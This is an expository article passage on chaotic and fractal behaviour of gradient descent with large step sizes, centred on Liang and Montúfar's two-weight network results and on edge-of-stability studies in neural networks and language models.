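Liang and Montúfar prove that arbitrarily close to any point on the boundary, there are starting points that lead to the saddle at the origin and, for every norm a global minimum can have, starting points that lead to a global minimum with exactly that norm.

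Minima with sharpness above 2/η are unstable, and the starts that reach them or the saddle have measure zero, so a random start will avoid both. A second theorem shows that the outcome is still unpredictable near the boundary. A random start in any neighbourhood of a boundary point, however small, has a positive probability of ending at a minimum whose sharpness lies in any given interval between the lowest possible value and 2/η. With η = 0.2, the sharpness can be anywhere from 2 to 10. Liang and Montúfar tested 640,000 starts in a square of side 0.3 that straddles the boundary, and both the norm of the final minimum and the number of steps needed to reach it varied widely.

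Every critical point of this loss is a global minimum, except for one strict saddle. The outcome of training can therefore be unpredictable even when the loss has no spurious minima and no non-strict saddles. The theorems also hold when a and b are vectors and the network computes their inner product.

### Each step triples an angle

The unpredictability comes from runs that start exactly on the boundary, which never leave it. On the boundary, t = η(ab − 1) always lies between −2 and 2, and each step of gradient descent changes t to t³ − 3t. If t = 2cos φ, then t³ − 3t = 2cos 3φ, so each step triples the angle φ. A difference of 10⁻¹⁰ between the angles of two runs therefore grows to about 1 radian in 21 steps, after which the runs are effectively unrelated.

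A run that starts slightly inside the boundary behaves like this for a while before it moves inwards and settles. Both the point at which it leaves and the minimum it reaches depend on tiny details of where it starts. During this phase η|ab − 1| can come close to 2, where a step multiplies the imbalance by nearly −3. Large steps therefore no longer reliably favour flat minima.

Liang and Montúfar measure the complexity of these runs by topological entropy. Two runs of N steps are distinguishable if they are farther apart than a fixed resolution at some step. If the number of distinguishable runs grows like e^(hN), the entropy is h. Sequences of coin flips have entropy log 2, because each flip doubles the number of possible sequences. The entropy of gradient descent on the two-weight loss is at least log 3, so the number of distinguishable runs at least triples with each step. For a run on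 the boundary, predicting one more step requires knowing roughly one more base-3 digit of the starting angle.

Runs can also be periodic, with any period. For example, a run that starts with both weights equal to √(1 + 2/η) alternates forever between that point and its opposite. Runs that start well inside the ellipse don't behave this way and usually settle quickly.

### Regularisation makes the boundary fractal

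Liang and Montúfar prove that with a small L2 penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²), whether a run converges at all becomes hard to predict near the boundary, even though the penalty reduces the hyperbola of minima to two points. In earlier sections, a large enough penalty kept runs bounded.

The case where the target is 0 instead of 1 shows how this happens. If b is exactly 0, the gradient of ½(ab)² is zero and the penalty multiplies a by 1 − ηλ at every step, so the run converges however large a is. If b is not quite 0, the run still converges if |ab| is below a bound that shrinks exponentially with a² + b². The convergence region therefore has an infinitely long, very thin spike along each axis. Gradient descent maps other parts of the region onto these spikes, so copies of them appear all along the boundary at ever smaller scales. Liang and Montúfar observed the same kind of shape for other targets.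 The spikes are too thin to see when λ is just above zero, and they widen as λ grows.

After the symmetries of the problem are removed, the boundary consists of three distorted copies of itself. For the loss ½(ab − ½)² + 0.1(a² + b²), Liang and Montúfar estimated the boundary's fractal dimension as 1.249 by counting how many small boxes are needed to cover it. A smooth curve has dimension 1. The higher dimension makes a more precise starting point less helpful. If we know the start only to within ε, the chance of wrongly predicting whether the run converges shrinks like ε^0.751, instead of in proportion to ε as it would with a smooth boundary. Knowing the start a thousand times more precisely therefore makes errors only about 180 times rarer.

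A run that converges to a minimum ends at either the nearest or the farthest one, but which of the two it reaches is also uncertain. Some starting points lead to the nearest minimum and others to the farthest, and both kinds exist arbitrarily close to infinitely many boundary points. With steps below about half the size that guarantees convergence, almost every run ends at the nearest minimum.

### Folding

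On a ball where f is L-smooth, a step of gradient descent is a one-to-one map if η is below 1/L, so it can stretch the ball but cannot fold it. Larger steps can send several points to the same place. In the two-weight problem, the map stretches and folds a region around the convergence boundary so that it covers itself three times. The boundary maps onto itself, so each of its three parts is a distorted copy of the whole. Repeated folding also mixes neighbouring points, which makes the outcome sensitive to the starting point.

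Folding also means that gradient descent has no conserved quantity like the imbalance, which gradient flow conserves. Liang and Montúfar prove that for any fixed η below 1, every continuous function of the two weights that gradient descent leaves unchanged is constant on the whole plane. This holds even for small η because the curvature grows with the weights, so any fixed step size is too large far enough from the origin.

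For larger networks the evidence is partly theoretical. If a matrix factorisation starts with weights that satisfy certain orthogonality conditions, as multiples of the identity matrix do, each singular value evolves like a separate two-weight problem, and all the theorems still apply. For networks with polynomial activations and losses, Liang and Montúfar prove that gradient descent covers its image evenly, outside a set of measure zero, for all but finitely many step sizes. The argument for chaos also requires a region that folds over itself and contains a convergence boundary, and they leave open whether one exists.

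### Large steps in real networks

Ordinary networks often train at the 2/η limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained many networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness. It usually rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it. While it hovered there, the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. They call this regime the edge of stability.

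In one of their runs, a small network trained on 5,000 colour photographs with η = 0.01, so the limit was 200. Once the sharpness passed it, the weights began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature. The oscillations grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later and then resumed falling. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at the edge, and the sharpness immediately started to rise towards its new limit, so the larger step size had evidently been holding it down.

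The proof of the PL rate does not cover such runs, since it requires the sharpness to stay below 2/η so that each step lowers the loss. A small enough η would meet this condition but make training slow. For a large convolutional network, the sharpness along gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,228, so η would have to stay below 0.0009 and training would take at least 16,600 steps. Training with η = 0.16 took 329 steps. For many of the networks, gradient descent followed the gradient-flow path until the sharpness reached 2/η and then left it. After that, results about where gradient flow ends cannot be used to predict where the run will end.

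*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes Damian and colleagues' explanation of why these runs do not diverge. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights swing across the valley, and higher-order terms of the loss turn the swings into a slow drift towards flatter regions. The two-weight network shows the same drift when overshooting shrinks the imbalance. But nothing pushes its sharpness back up towards the limit, so a run with η = 0.5 ends at a sharpness of 3.25 instead of near 4. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that matrix factorisation often leaves such a gap between the final sharpness and 2/η. It constructs a simple function on which runs end just below 2/η, as they do on neural networks.

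Training at the edge of stability can still be predictable. *Rod Flow* (2026) describes a phase after the first spikes in which the oscillations change smoothly, and approximates it with a differential equation. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses another continuous-time model that reproduces the spikes in the loss and the oscillating sharpness.

### Where chaos begins in a ReLU network

Liang and Montúfar looked for both regimes in a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, trained on 50 photographs from two classes. They used the same random initialization each time and varied the step size. Over a range of smaller step sizes, the final sharpness closely followed the curve 2/η, as Cohen and colleagues had found. With larger steps, it varied erratically across almost the whole range below 2/η, and the norm of the final weights was just as erratic. Training with momentum also had an orderly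 and an erratic regime, although the sharpness in the orderly one did not match the predicted limit.

They also trained a smaller network with η = 0.05 from 90,000 starting points, arranged in a grid on a random plane in parameter space. The starts that led to a good fit, a poor fit or divergence formed fractal-looking patterns, with or without weight decay. But these starts were between 36 and 48 units from the origin, whereas a standard random start for a ReLU network of this size is about 10 units away. So such regions exist, but ordinary training would not normally start there.

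### How close real training comes

Most training uses random batches and optimisers other than plain gradient descent, which changes what the limit applies to. With SGD, the sharpness of the full loss stays below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites work by Andreyev and Beneventano showing that the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient settles at 2/η instead. For other optimisers, the predicted limit can be far off. In *The Road Taken* (2026), the measured value for AdaGrad, which scales each parameter's steps by its past gradients, was 1.4 times the prediction at η = 0.01 and 21 times at η = 0.1.

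Language models also train near the edge of stability. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found that the sharpness of GPT-style transformers, adjusted for the optimiser, stayed at the predicted limit while the step size was constant. For models too large to measure this way, they search for the smallest step along the current update that would raise the loss. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, this estimate of curvature fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it, while the shrinking step size raised the limit.

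Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a transformer with 150 million parameters at the best step size for each batch size. They then restarted training from saved checkpoints with many combinations of step size and batch size to see which made it unstable. They conclude that most language-model training takes place at an edge of stability, which is set by the step size for large batches and by noise for small and medium ones. Cai and colleagues studied models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and found the edge only for large batches, but they varied only the step size, so they could not tell whether an instability came from step size or noise.

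These measurements concern the point at which a local approximation of the loss becomes unstable. In the two-weight network, the outcome becomes unpredictable near a different limit, where the run itself stops converging. The step size at this second limit can be nearly twice as large as at the first. None of these studies measured how close a large model comes to the second limit, so they do not show whether its training is chaotic.

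There is more evidence of regular behaviour at moderate step sizes. According to Liang and Montúfar, Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that large steps favour balanced minima in matrix factorisation. Their theorem covers only step sizes below a third of the largest step size at which any minimum is stable, and only some of the starting points from which training converges. For the starting point (2, 0.25), it applies up to η = ⅓, well below the critical value of 0.888.

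In the experiments by Meterez and colleagues, the loss of the language model was also predictable late in training. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at a checkpoint and continued training. From the checkpoint at 80% of training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for the next 7 to 9% of the token budget. From the checkpoints at 10% and 20%, it failed within 0.3% of the budget. Many minima have the same loss, so even an accurate prediction of the loss does not determine which one the run will reach.
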